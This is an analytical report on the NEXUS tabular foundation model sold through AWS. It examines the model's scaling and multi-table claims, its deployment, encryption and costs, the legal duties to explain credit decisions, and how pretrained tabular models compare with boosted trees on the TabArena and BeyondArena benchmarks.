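AWS lists a "billion-row capability" for NEXUS and says it processes massive datasets "without truncation or sampling". *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* puts the second version of TabPFN at about 10,000 rows and TabICL at about 500,000. Kumo claims its own model handles more than 100 million rows, spread over dozens of tables.

The main obstacle is that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for skipping training on the new table. At that rate, TabPFN-3's 107 seconds for a million rows on one GPU would become about 3.4 years for a billion. AWS runs NEXUS on a machine with eight GPUs. Even if eight GPUs as fast as the one used for TabPFN-3 split the work perfectly, one pass would take about five months. The stored results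 would grow to about 7,000 GiB, more than six times the combined memory of the AWS machine's GPUs.

If NEXUS really learns from a billion labelled rows, it must work differently. Linear attention would help, as would a fixed-size summary like the one in Garnelo's neural process. TabDPT uses retrieval, which looks up the most relevant known rows for each prediction. Each prediction then uses only a small part of the table, so a sceptical customer might not accept the phrase "without sampling", even though retrieval isn't random sampling.

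The claim would be much less impressive if AWS means a billion rows to predict, because a model can process those in batches. The telephone company could supply 100,000 labelled customers and ask for predictions on a billion calls, and many existing models could make those predictions given enough time. AWS doesn't specify which kind of row it means.

Only about half a year before the AWS post, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked how to scale to "billions of in-context points", meaning labelled rows, and considered this a tough engineering problem. A single table of a billion rows would also have a tenth as many rows as AWS gives for NEXUS's entire pretraining collection.

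Convincing evidence would include the running time, hardware and accuracy on a billion-row table, and the accuracy using only a random million of its rows. If the two accuracies were about equal, there would be little reason to pay to process the other 999 million.

### One table or several

AWS says that NEXUS "connects related data across disparate tables automatically", but Kumo says NEXUS takes a "single flat table only". If Kumo is right, the telephone company still has to count each customer's tickets before using the model.

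AWS's example code is more consistent with Kumo's account. A developer calls `fit(X_train, y_train)`, where `X_train` is one table of features and `y_train` is the column of outcomes. As shown, the command has no input for a second table or for the customer numbers that would link it to the first. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Model Training*, a guide to Kumo's software, describes a `fit` command that takes both a training table and a graph representing the linked tables.

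AWS may be using "connects" loosely. Its heading for this feature, "cross-schema reasoning", could mean that NEXUS applies what it learned from tables with one layout to tables with another, as any tabular foundation model does. Or separate software might join the tables before NEXUS receives them. Kumo's survey describes the market in early 2026, so Fundamental could also have added the feature later. In the investors' posts, Oak mentions relational data and Headline mentions linked tables, but neither says that a customer can give NEXUS several tables at once.

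Kumo sells software for linked tables, so it has an interest in stressing the difference. It argues that flattening several tables into one permanently destroys information, such as the connections in a fraud ring whose members are six or seven links apart. This is partly right. If customers 1 and 2 both complained about the same faulty phone mast, a column of ticket totals hides the connection. But a data scientist who suspects a problem could add a column with the number of other customers on that mast who have left, so the information is lost only if nobody thinks to compute it. Fundamental promises to spare users this work, so relying on them to think of it is still a real weakness. Fundamental could resolve the dispute with one worked example that starts from two linked tables.

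### What the fit command does

AWS describes `fit` as the step in which the user trains a model. Fundamental promised at launch that there would be no "manual training", which does not rule out automatic training. In their August paper, however, Garnelo and Czarnecki say that NEXUS and TabPFN work the same way as their test of Claude, in which Claude received all the labelled rows as input and was not fine-tuned.

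The name of NEXUS's `fit` command does not show what the command does with the training rows. NEXUS follows the conventions of scikit-learn, where every prediction method has a `fit` command, and a developer could type the same line for three other models that handle the rows differently. A message in sample code from Neuralk, another developer of tabular models, explains that fitting only saves the training rows for later. TabPFN-3 can also process those rows in advance, while Mitra-v2 normally fine-tunes its network on them.

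The white paper suggests that NEXUS would be fine-tuned. In it, Garnelo and Czarnecki expect a universal predictor to be pretrained and then trained further on each new task, because the second stage fits it more closely to the task. They warn that such models generally need the most computation. Less than a year later, they called NEXUS an in-context learner, which would not need the second stage. Fundamental may have chosen a simpler design than the one in the white paper, or the August paper may have left out an optional second stage.

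Fine-tuning would make the billion-row claim more believable, since a network can train on a long table in batches, and the time grows only in proportion to the table's length. But it would contradict the August paper. A firm that has to delete a former customer's data could remove the row and run `fit` again if the command only stores rows, but if it changes the weights, traces of the row could remain in the firm's copy of the model until the firm repeats the training. Timing `fit` on tables of different lengths would give a first indication of which it does, because saving rows should take little longer than uploading them, whereas fine-tuning a large network usually takes much longer.

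## Running NEXUS on Amazon's cloud, and what customers use it for

The best-documented way to run NEXUS is through SageMaker AI, Amazon's service for training and running prediction models. On 3 June 2026, Amazon added NEXUS to JumpStart, SageMaker's catalogue of ready-made models, and published instructions in a blog post. Fundamental also takes enquiries directly and promises deployment on any cloud.

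### One job from start to finish

Suppose the telephone company wants a prediction for customer 7. It first subscribes to NEXUS on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for other companies' software. It then deploys the model as an endpoint, a running copy that accepts requests from the company's programs. The endpoint uses a whole ml.p5en.48xlarge machine, which has eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. AWS isolates the machine from the network and reserves it for the telephone company.

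A developer installs Fundamental's Python package, which uploads the table to a bucket, a storage area in the company's own AWS account. The developer then calls `fit` on customers 1 to 6. Calling `predict` with customer 7's months and tickets returns a label, "left" or "stayed". Calling `predict_proba` returns a probability for each label, perhaps 0.9 and 0.1. To forecast next year's spending, the developer would use `NEXUSRegressor` instead of `NEXUSClassifier` and get a dollar amount. The results go back into the bucket, where the company's other software can read them.

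AWS doesn't describe any output that explains a prediction. It doesn't mention an accuracy score either, so customers still have to test the predictions themselves. AWS promises results "in days instead of months". The commands take minutes to type, so most of that time is presumably spent collecting records, getting approval and testing.

According to AWS's *Service restrictions and quotas*, an endpoint can normally spend at most 60 seconds on a request, and Marketplace models can't use SageMaker's asynchronous mode, which queues longer jobs. TabPFN-3 needs more than 60 seconds for one pass over a million rows on one GPU, so a large NEXUS `fit` could easily exceed the limit. NEXUS may avoid this by replying to the request immediately and continuing to work in the background.

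The rules also block Marketplace models from reaching other AWS services, which should prevent NEXUS from fetching a table from the bucket itself. Either Amazon's software transfers the files in and out, or Fundamental has an exemption. A buyer with large tables should ask which arrangement applies, because it affects speed and security.

Reading and writing files in a bucket suits a weekly list of customers likely to leave, but is less suited to card payments, where a fraud check has to finish while the customer waits. Jeremy Fraenkel told VentureBeat that the required speed "depends on the use case", and AWS gives no response times. A card issuer would have to measure them before relying on NEXUS for fraud checks.

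### Who sells the model, and who can see what

Amazon is the seller of record, so customers buy NEXUS from Amazon, not from Fundamental. They can pay with credits already in their AWS accounts. Fraenkel called the partnership a "very unique agreement" and said only one other AI company had one as deep. Fundamental is also Amazon's customer, since it trained NEXUS on Amazon's machines. Amazon also competes with Fundamental through its own model, Mitra-v2.

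A bank doesn't want to send its customers' records to a start-up, and Fundamental doesn't want to hand over weights that someone could copy and run without paying. Installing NEXUS in the customer's cloud environment lets the bank avoid sending its records to Fundamental but makes the weights easier to copy, so Fundamental and Amazon encrypt the model.

| | Customer | Fundamental | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
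| The customer's table | Can see it | Has no access through the described workflow | Stores and processes it |
| Predictions | Can see them | Has no access through the described workflow | Stores them |
| Weights and architecture | Can't see them | Can see them | Hosts them in encrypted form; its access to the key is undisclosed |

Network isolation is the main safeguard for the table. AWS explains in its general rules for Marketplace sellers that a model can't call services on the internet, so NEXUS couldn't send Fundamental a copy of the records even if it were programmed to. The same rules stop buyers from opening the model's files or accessing the machine it runs on. As for Amazon's own staff, AWS (2026) states in a conference presentation that no person or system can log in to the host machines or read the memory of a customer's machine. Customers have to trust Amazon on this, as they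 already do with other data they store there.

The computer has to decrypt a model before it can make predictions, so the protection depends on who controls the key. In one solution, published by NVIDIA, the provider delivers the model encrypted, and a process called attestation checks the receiving machine's hardware and software before the model runs. AWS (2025) announced a similar tool for its own machines. It takes a cryptographic measurement of everything installed on a machine and compares it with an approved one. Amazon's key service can then block decryption on a machine that fails. If an administrator added a program to copy the weights, the measurement would change and the model would stay encrypted. NEXUS may use something like this, but the public descriptions don't explain its encryption.

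Fraenkel's claim to VentureBeat that Fundamental is "the first, and currently only, company to have built such a solution" is too broad. AWS (2022) had already published a design for running a seller's model in the buyer's private cloud while protecting both the buyer's data and the seller's software. Prior Labs now also offers TabPFN-3.5-Plus through SageMaker, with nearly the same `fit` and `predict` commands. Fraenkel may have meant something narrower, such as a particular way of keeping the weights encrypted, but he would have to describe the method before anyone could compare it with the others.

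### What a month costs

The machine's price starts at $72.795 an hour, according to CloudPrice's *ml.p5en.48xlarge*, a page on a price-tracking site that still listed that price in July 2026. In late November, RunsOn's *p5en EC2 instance family* listed the same hardware without SageMaker at $63.30 in three US regions. Adding 15% gives exactly $72.795, so the SageMaker price probably hasn't changed. Running the machine continuously for a month (730 hours) costs $53,140, or $66,421 in Tokyo, where the hourly price is $90.988. The Tokyo price matters for Fundamental's plans in Japan.

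The NEXUS software fee is extra, and AWS doesn't state it in the June post. An NVIDIA software package for public-sector buyers costs $8 an hour on the same hardware, according to its AWS Marketplace listing. Fundamental's fee could be much higher, since the company has announced seven-figure contracts. Even $1 million a year would be $83,333 a month, more than the machine itself costs.

To cover these costs, each additional correct prediction must be worth at least

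v = C / (N × d)

where C is the monthly cost, N is the number of predictions a month, and d is the gain in accuracy over the firm's existing method. Fraenkel told VentureBeat that half a percent more accuracy is worth billions of dollars to a bank. The table borrows his half a percent as an assumption and treats it as half a percentage point, so that d = 0.005. The software fees are assumptions as well.

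| Assumed software fee | Monthly cost | Break-even value at 100,000 predictions | At 1 million | At 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $53,140 | $106.28 | $10.63 | $0.11 |
| $8 an hour | $58,980 | $117.96 | $11.80 | $0.12 |
| $1 million a year | $136,474 | $272.95 | $27.29 | $0.27 |

Suppose the telephone company has a million customers and makes one prediction per customer each month. With NEXUS, 5,000 more of those predictions would be right. If keeping a customer is worth $200 and one in ten accepts an offer to stay, correctly spotting a leaver is worth $20 before the cost of the offer. At that rate, the 5,000 predictions would be worth $100,000, which covers the machine and an $8 fee but not a $1 million contract. The real value would be lower, because some of the 5,000 would be loyal customers whom the old method had wrongly flagged, and correcting those errors saves only the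 cost of the offers.

Some banks could gain the billions Fraenkel describes, but not on every task. At $50 per correct prediction, gaining a billion dollars a year requires 20 million more correct predictions. If accuracy rises by half a percentage point, that takes 4 billion predictions a year. A large card issuer might process that many payments. But if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, approving everything is already 99.9% accurate, so no method can add half a percentage point. A bank would do better to judge fraud detection by the money lost to missed fraud and the good payments wrongly refused.

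Firms can reduce the bill by running NEXUS only when they need it. According to the AWS Marketplace listing for another SageMaker model, software and machine charges continue until the customer deletes the endpoint. At four hours a week, the machine would cost about $1,260 a month. AWS doesn't say whether the results of `fit` survive deleting the endpoint, so customers might have to run `fit` again each session. Customers can also use one endpoint for several questions. If it runs all month and handles five, the machine costs about $10,600 a month per question.

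Savings on staff also matter. AWS says that teams of data scientists normally take three to six months to build and deploy a model for a single use. If one data scientist costs $15,000 a month, three to six months of that person's work costs $45,000 to $90,000, about as much as running the machine continuously for one or two months. The labour saved on a single question therefore pays for NEXUS only briefly, unless the team is large. NEXUS makes much more financial sense for a firm with dozens of questions, the kind of customer Fundamental describes.

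### Customers without names

Fundamental said in its launch announcement that it had seven-figure contracts with Fortune 100 companies, the hundred largest in the United States by revenue. They were using the model to forecast demand and to predict prices and customer churn (customers leaving). Neither Fundamental's announcement nor AWS's post names a customer or reports a measured result. VentureBeat says the model "is being used" to predict hospital readmissions but doesn't identify a hospital.

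Large companies often forbid suppliers to name them, so the lack of customer names doesn't mean the contracts are fictitious. But a contract shows only that a company was willing to pay, perhaps for a trial, not that NEXUS beat the company's existing forecasts. Fundamental could publish any improvement without naming the customer, for example by reporting the error in a retailer's weekly sales forecast before and after switching to NEXUS.

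Other published uses are suggestions. SiliconANGLE mentions floods, store traffic and a factory that uploads equipment readings to predict the next breakdown. AWS lists a dozen more under finance, healthcare, manufacturing and retail as areas where NEXUS "can create value". Several fit the model well, including equipment failures and demand for stock, but others don't. Extracting data from the text of regulatory filings is a job for an LLM, and explaining why shoppers abandon online carts requires more than predicting which shoppers will.

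Setting prices is harder because, as with the telephone company's support line, a prediction doesn't show what a change would cause. A hotel charges more in busy weeks, so its records show high prices alongside full rooms, but raising the price in a quiet week would drive guests away. The hotel would learn more by varying its prices at random. The "price prediction" in Fundamental's contracts may be an easier task, such as forecasting the market price of a material.

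### The Flint water crisis

Fundamental also promotes NEXUS as a way to prevent disasters. According to VentureBeat, the company says the model can predict pipe corrosion from sensor data and maintenance records, and that such monitoring could have prevented dangerous water contamination in Flint, Michigan.

In the official account, decisions by public agencies caused the crisis. In April 2014 Flint, then run by a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped using treated water from Detroit and began to draw its supply from the Flint River. Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality did not require the city to add corrosion control, the treatment that stops water from dissolving metal out of pipes, and lead got into the drinking water. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, which Michigan's governor appointed, found in its final report in March 2016 that the department had misinterpreted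 the federal rule on lead and copper, and held it primarily responsible.

The federal rule exists because corrosive water dissolves lead pipes, so nobody needed a forecast to know this. People also gave plenty of warnings. Residents complained soon after the switch, and in October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it was corroding parts. In June 2015 a specialist at the Environmental Protection Agency warned about the missing treatment. Flint didn't return to Detroit's water until October 2015. The task force found that state officials had tried to discredit people who raised the alarm, and those same officials would have received a model's warning.

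Prediction later helped Flint with a different problem. The city's records of which homes had lead pipes were unreliable, and digging to check was expensive. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) used boosted trees and other statistical methods to estimate where the lead pipes were, so that crews could go to the most likely addresses first. This work supports the claim that a model can help an agency that has already decided to act, which is more modest than Fundamental's claim.

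### Explaining a refused loan

AWS lists credit risk among the uses of NEXUS. Lenders need more than a prediction for this use, because refused applicants have a legal right to an explanation.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require a lender to notify applicants of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. "You failed to reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The rule's official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can list "length of employment" without explaining how it affected the score. Models that are too complicated to explain are not exempt. If a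 credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score the lender used.

European law goes further into how the decision was made. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people and entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve every NEXUS recommendation.

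In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025, a company had refused a woman a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

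The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a more specific right. When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated means, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals, but not fraud detection, as high-risk. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A lender's obligations in December 2026 therefore rest more firmly on data protection and consumer credit law.

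A lender could meet part of these duties without seeing inside NEXUS, by changing one column at a time and asking for a new prediction. Suppose it refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, and an applicant gets 31%. It replaces each of the applicant's figures with one typical of people it only just approves. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| Change | Predicted risk of default |
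|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Debt payments from 45% of income to 30% | 19% |
| Late payments from two to none | 24% |
| Time in job from 8 months to 36 | 28% |

Debt comes out as the main reason, followed by late payments and time in the job. NEXUS's repeatable predictions make such comparisons easier, but the method can miss reasons that overlap. If either high debt or late payments is enough for the model to rate an applicant as risky, correcting only one of them barely changes the prediction, so both look unimportant. The lender would have to test combinations as well. With 30 columns there are 435 pairs, which is manageable for one applicant but takes a lot of computation for thousands of refusals. Some combinations will also describe very rare people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model's predictions for them may be unreliable.

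With a small boosted-tree model, the lender can check such an explanation against the trees. It can't do this with NEXUS, so it would need Fundamental to guarantee access to old versions of the model, in case an applicant complains later, and to describe what the model uses besides the columns' values. If NEXUS uses knowledge from its pretraining to interpret the name of an employer or neighbourhood, that name could act as a proxy for the applicant's ethnic origin. The lender can compare refusal rates between groups, but finding the cause of a difference is much harder without being able to inspect the model.

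AWS says that SageMaker AI meets GDPR requirements "by default". Secure storage can help with this, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant an explanation. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice also held that a company can't withhold an explanation just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A lender that uses NEXUS can't hand over the design because it has only an encrypted copy, so its contract would have to require Fundamental to disclose the design when a court asks.

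## How accurate pretrained tabular models are, and where NEXUS stands

A company that can't look inside NEXUS can still measure its accuracy. Researchers have tested many other pretrained tabular models, mostly on two public benchmarks, TabArena and BeyondArena. The best of these models now beat tuned boosted trees on most small and medium-sized tables, but not on every kind of business data. Fundamental doesn't appear to have published a score for NEXUS on either benchmark.

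### How TabArena works

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, because older benchmarks stayed the same even after people found flaws in them. It has 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. The datasets have 748 to 150,000 rows and 4 to 1,776 columns.

The benchmark divides each dataset into thirds. A method trains on two thirds and predicts the other, rotating until each third has been the test data once. Results on small datasets are noisy, so *TabArena* runs this procedure ten times for datasets of up to 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones, dividing the data anew each time. The 17 small datasets and 34 larger ones give 17 × 30 + 34 × 9 = 816 splits.

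Boosted trees and other conventional methods can enter the ranking with default settings, tuned, or tuned and ensembled. Tuning means trying many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and tree size, for up to an hour each, and keeping the one that predicts best on rows held back from the training data. Ensembling merges the predictions from several of these combinations. Pretrained models usually enter with their default settings, so the tuned conventional methods get much more preparation than they do.

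Errors on different datasets come in different units, such as dollars or degrees, so TabArena counts wins instead of averaging errors. It then turns the wins into Elo ratings. If methods A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A predicts better than B on a given split is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program finds the ratings that best fit all the head-to-head results, with each dataset counting equally. A random forest with default settings always has a rating of 1000.

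In September 2026, a model called Causilo scored 1792.9 points and Google's TabFM 1764.4, according to Le Fil IA's *Nums AI lance Causilo, un modèle de fondation tabulaire* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news article. With a 28.5-point lead, Causilo would win about 54% of comparisons with TabFM (1/(1 + 10^(−0.071)) ≈ 0.54). One of TabArena's maintainers ran Causilo independently and got 1794. The leading models' margins of error overlapped, so Causilo's lead could easily have been luck.

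Elo ignores how large each win is. Improvability captures this better: it is the percentage by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for that split. *TabAbax* (2026) reports both measures for the regression datasets in BeyondArena. TabPFN-3.5 is 109 Elo points ahead of RealMLP, a conventional neural network that users train afresh on each table. That lead implies that TabPFN-3.5 wins 65% of comparisons between the two. But the average improvability is 5.9% for TabPFN-3.5 and 6.2% for the tuned and ensembled RealMLP, so a company switching between them might hardly notice a difference.

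### The standings in autumn 2026

When TabArena launched in 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that boosted trees were still strong contenders and that pretrained models excelled on smaller datasets. A year later, pretrained models held all the top places except those held by automatic systems that combine many models. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the model developer Neuralk, gives the official ratings for 16 November, when the leaderboard had 109 entries. The list below adds some September ratings for comparison.

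| Method | TabArena Elo | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, updated version | 1998 | 16 November |
| Kumo Tabular, largest size | 1971 | 16 November |
| Seldon (fourth place) | 1904 | 16 November |
| TabPFN-3.5 | about 1850 | September |
| Causilo | 1793 | September |
| TabFM | 1764 | September |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1420 | September |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | fixed |

The LightGBM rating comes from the Google study of coding agents described earlier. The TabPFN-3.5 rating is an estimate that adds the 84-point lead over TabFM reported by Prior Labs to TabFM's 1764 points. Ratings from different dates are only roughly comparable, because they depend on which other methods are rated. Kumo Tabular, NVIDIA's model, had 1962 points on 19 October and gained nine in the following month, probably just because the other methods had changed.

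Amazon's Mitra-v2 is harder to rank. In *Mitra-v2*, a blog post of 10 November, Kong (2026) says the model leads the single models on TabArena. (This is Chris Kong of Amazon, not the Kong who led the work on TabFM.) The claim doesn't match the official standings, which had Kumo Tabular in first place three weeks earlier and LimiX-2 ahead of it six days later. Kong may be referring to an earlier date or a narrower category.

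The order of the top models means little. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 1862 to 2124 points for its largest model, which is far wider than any gap between the top entries. In October that model ranked ten points above LimiX-2, even though it won only 49% of their direct comparisons, because it did better against the other models.

The lead over boosted trees is much more solid. All three sizes of Kumo Tabular scored more than 300 points above the best tuned and ensembled trees and conventional neural networks. A 300-point gap implies winning 85% of comparisons, so the older method would still win about one in seven, and a company usually cares about one particular table. Rankings also depend on the choice of datasets. In *OmniTabBench* (2026), TabPFN ranked best on average, but a boosted-tree program or a conventional neural network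 sometimes came first on random subsets of fewer than 50 datasets.

Developers can also fit their models to a benchmark without training on its answers, by keeping the design changes that raise the score. Qu and colleagues used parts of TabArena and BeyondArena to check progress during development. They argue that this did little harm, since Kumo Tabular also ranks first on five benchmarks they hadn't used for this. That is reasonable evidence, although the same team reports all the results.

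### BeyondArena and the trouble with random splits

TabArena's datasets suit random splits. Such data is usually called IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning the training and test rows come from the same source, with no drift over time and no grouping. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues built BeyondArena to include data that breaks this assumption, and described it in *Beyond IID*, first published in June 2026.

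They give the example of two analysts with the same card payments. One is looking for past frauds to investigate. A random split is fair for this analyst because the payments to check come from the same period as the known cases. The other wants to stop fraud on new payments and has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones, because a random split would overstate the model's accuracy.

The telephone company is usually in the second position. Suppose a competitor launches a cheap plan in October and customers start leaving for a new reason. If a random two thirds of the rows were used for training, they would include about two thirds of October's customers, so the method could learn about the plan before being tested. A method trained on data up to September would have no examples of these departures, and neither would the company on 1 October.

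Grouped rows cause a similar problem. If the table has a row per customer per month, a random split puts some of customer 3's months in the training data and others in the test data. A method can then score well by recognising customer 3, which would not help with new customers or in a country the company has just entered. A grouped split avoids this by putting all the rows from one customer, hospital or country in either the training data or the test data.

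Purucker and colleagues examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. They split 103 of these at random, 21 by time and 18 by group. The training sets ranged from about a hundred rows to a million. They compared 11 models, three of which were pretrained: TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. The other eight were linear or logistic regression, two kinds of random forest, the three common boosted-tree programs, and the neural networks RealMLP and TabM. They tuned these conventional models with 25 random combinations of settings and then ensembled them, but used the pretrained models without tuning or fine-tuning.

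| Part of the benchmark | Pretrained models against tuned conventional ones | After allowing for the number of rows |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits | Ahead | – |
| Up to 10,000 training rows | Ahead | – |
| 10,000 to 100,000 training rows | Competitive | – |
| More than 100,000 training rows | Well behind | – |
| More than 100 columns | Behind | No significant disadvantage |
| Split by time | Behind | No significant disadvantage |
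| Split by group | Behind | Still behind |

The last column matters because the categories overlap. Of the datasets split by time, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. For datasets with many columns, the figures were 35% and 4%. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT didn't run on the large tables, so the benchmark substituted the scores of a default random forest. A model that was bad only at large tables would therefore also look bad at forecasting.

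To separate these effects, Purucker and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the best pretrained model's rank on each dataset from the dataset's properties. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and being split by group made a significant difference. But just 21 datasets were split by time, so the analysis could have missed a real disadvantage on those.

Pretrained models were significantly better than the other models on half of the benchmark's datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. They clearly lost on the remaining 42 datasets. Several of the paper's authors helped build the pretrained models in the comparison, and some are affiliated with Prior Labs, which makes the findings unfavourable to those models more believable. However, the benchmark's own preparation of the group column worked against the pretrained model TabPFN-2.6,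 which improved substantially on grouped data when the researchers switched that preparation off.

Business records often have these awkward properties, since they accumulate over time, the same customers and shops recur, and the tables can be very long. But many business questions have far fewer examples than the company has records. A bank with ten million payments may have only a few thousand loan defaults, and a factory may have a few hundred breakdowns. Row counts in BeyondArena refer to the labelled training table, so questions about a few thousand cases fall in the range where pretrained models do well.

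### What the newer models changed

In September, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned neural networks still led on large tables and on data split by time or group. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on both kinds of split for tables of up to 100,000 rows. Its grouped result is not fully comparable with BeyondArena's original results, because Prior Labs gave its models the group identifier in some datasets where BeyondArena removes it.

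Kumo Tabular overtook it in October, with 1426 points to 1376. BeyondArena gives 1000 points to XGBoost with default settings, so its ratings can't be compared with TabArena's. Qu and colleagues also report where their model does worst. On datasets split by time, it came third, three points behind TabPFN-3.5 in first place. On grouped data, it came fourth, behind tuned and ensembled versions of RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM. On tables with more than 100,000 training rows, it came ninth, and seven of the eight entries above it were conventional models.

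The newer models therefore lead the overall ranking and have caught up on time-ordered data, but they remain weak on grouped data and very long tables. Kumo Tabular's training tables had at most 60,000 rows, with no drift or grouping. When a table has more than 200,000 training rows, each run of the model uses a sample of 200,000 by default, while conventional methods can learn from all the rows.

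This makes AWS's claim that NEXUS handles a billion rows more interesting. If NEXUS could predict better than LightGBM trained on the same billion rows, it would solve a problem that its best-known competitors haven't. But a model can run on a long table without predicting well, as Kumo Tabular does when it runs on tables of a million rows and still comes ninth.

Pretrained tabular models handle text better than they used to. On STRABLE, a benchmark of 108 tables with columns such as names, addresses or notes, Prior Labs reports that its best version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the strongest conventional method, based on XGBoost, on 98% of splits. Columns with many different codes are still difficult. In an artificial test by Neuralk with a column of 1,000 categories, the four best pretrained models were right about 74% of the time, compared with 81% for a perfect method.

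### Linked tables

Neither benchmark covers relational data, where the telephone company's customers, tickets and payments are in separate tables. Developers have built models specifically for such databases. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler approach, which automatically flattens the database into one table and gives it to an ordinary single-table model.

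The flattening program uses fixed formulas and needs no training. For customer 7, it would collect all the tickets with that customer number dated up to the moment of prediction and summarise each column separately, for instance as a count or an average. It doesn't combine different columns, such as a ticket's length and its topic, because identifying which ones matter requires the outcomes. The pretrained model does that afterwards.

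On each of six benchmarks, a system of this type beat all the foundation models built for relational data. The comparison is incomplete because most of the rival models had published results for only some of the benchmarks. The researchers also have a stake in the result because they developed RDBLearn, one of the two flattening systems. The other, Prior Labs' TabPFN-Rel, ranked first among 12 methods on a separate set of 21 relational tasks. Replacing its single-table model with the new version raised its score on those tasks by almost 90 Elo points, with no change to how it handled links between tables.

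Xu and colleagues also tried the reverse, splitting each ordinary table into several linked tables, which added no information. RDBLearn handled the unnecessary links best. KumoRFM-2, a model built for relational data, did fairly well but ran out of memory in four cases.

These results weaken Kumo's case against flattening, since models using flattened data won on these benchmarks despite any information lost. If NEXUS needs a flat table, as Kumo says, a customer could probably use a similar program to make one. Fundamental would then have to show that NEXUS predicts better from that table than a free model does.

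### Tests closer to business decisions

A more accurate model is worth paying for only if it increases what the company earns. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) compared four pretrained models with the best of three tuned boosted-tree programs on five customer-churn datasets, measuring the expected profit from using each model to choose which customers to target. The pretrained model did significantly better in six of the 20 comparisons, and the boosted trees did significantly better in none.

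TabPFN-3.5 produced significantly more profit than the boosted trees on two datasets, by 0.175 per customer (1.9%) on one and 0.597 (7.6%) on the other. For a telephone company with a million customers, the smaller gain would be worth 175,000 in the study's currency units. On the other three datasets, the study found no significant difference between any of the pretrained models and the trees.

In Huang's November study of company earnings, several of the tree-based methods that TabFM beat were faster than it. *FTFM* (2026) gives a better idea of the difference. On a dataset of departing bank customers, CatBoost took 11 times as long to fit as TabPFN-3, but TabPFN-3 took four times as long to make predictions. On a dataset of a million credit-card records, CatBoost took four times as long to fit, and TabPFN-3 took 55 times as long to make predictions. These ratios are rough because the methods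 may have used different hardware. They suggest that pretrained models save the most time when a company asks many new questions, and less when it asks the same one millions of times a day, as it does when checking card payments.

Pretrained models also differ greatly in prediction speed. Among TabArena's ten best entries in November, the typical time to predict 1,000 rows ranged from under 0.1 seconds to over 8 seconds. Qu and colleagues found that Kumo Tabular predicted 36 times faster than LimiX-2 on the same type of GPU, with almost the same accuracy.

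### Published evidence on NEXUS

NEXUS is not one of the 11 models in *Beyond IID*. It is also absent from the top ten of BeyondArena's regression ranking, as *TabAbax* reproduces it, and from the six leading models that Neuralk compared directly with Seldon on TabArena. No independent customer test of NEXUS seems to be public. NEXUS could still be a low-ranked entry among the 109 on TabArena, or a customer could have compared it with other models and kept the results private.

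The launch announcement, AWS's post and the August paper on language models report no tests of NEXUS. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether NEXUS is better or worse than its rivals.

Fundamental could test NEXUS publicly without revealing its design. Neuralk keeps the weights of its Seldon+ model private, but it ran the model on TabArena's classification datasets and published the rating, marked as its own result. Prior Labs does the same with its closed versions of TabPFN. If NEXUS took five minutes for each of TabArena's 816 splits, the whole benchmark would take 68 hours on the AWS machine and cost about $5,000. Fundamental also has access to people who know the field well. Gaël Varoquaux, who co-wrote *Beyond IID*, is part of the company's technical core, according to the investor Headline.

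A TabArena rating for NEXUS would still leave some doubt, because the model may have seen the benchmark's public datasets during its training.

### A fair test

A customer's private data avoids that problem, since NEXUS can't have seen it. Suppose the telephone company wants to predict who will leave within 90 days, and sets a cut-off of 1 July 2026. The test rows describe customers on that date, and the company now knows which of them had left by the end of September. The training rows should describe customers on 1 April or earlier, because the 90-day outcome for a row from May wasn't known on 1 July. Repeating the test with cut-offs in January and April would show whether the result depends on one unusual quarter. If the company plans to use the model in a new country, it should also keep one country out of the training data.

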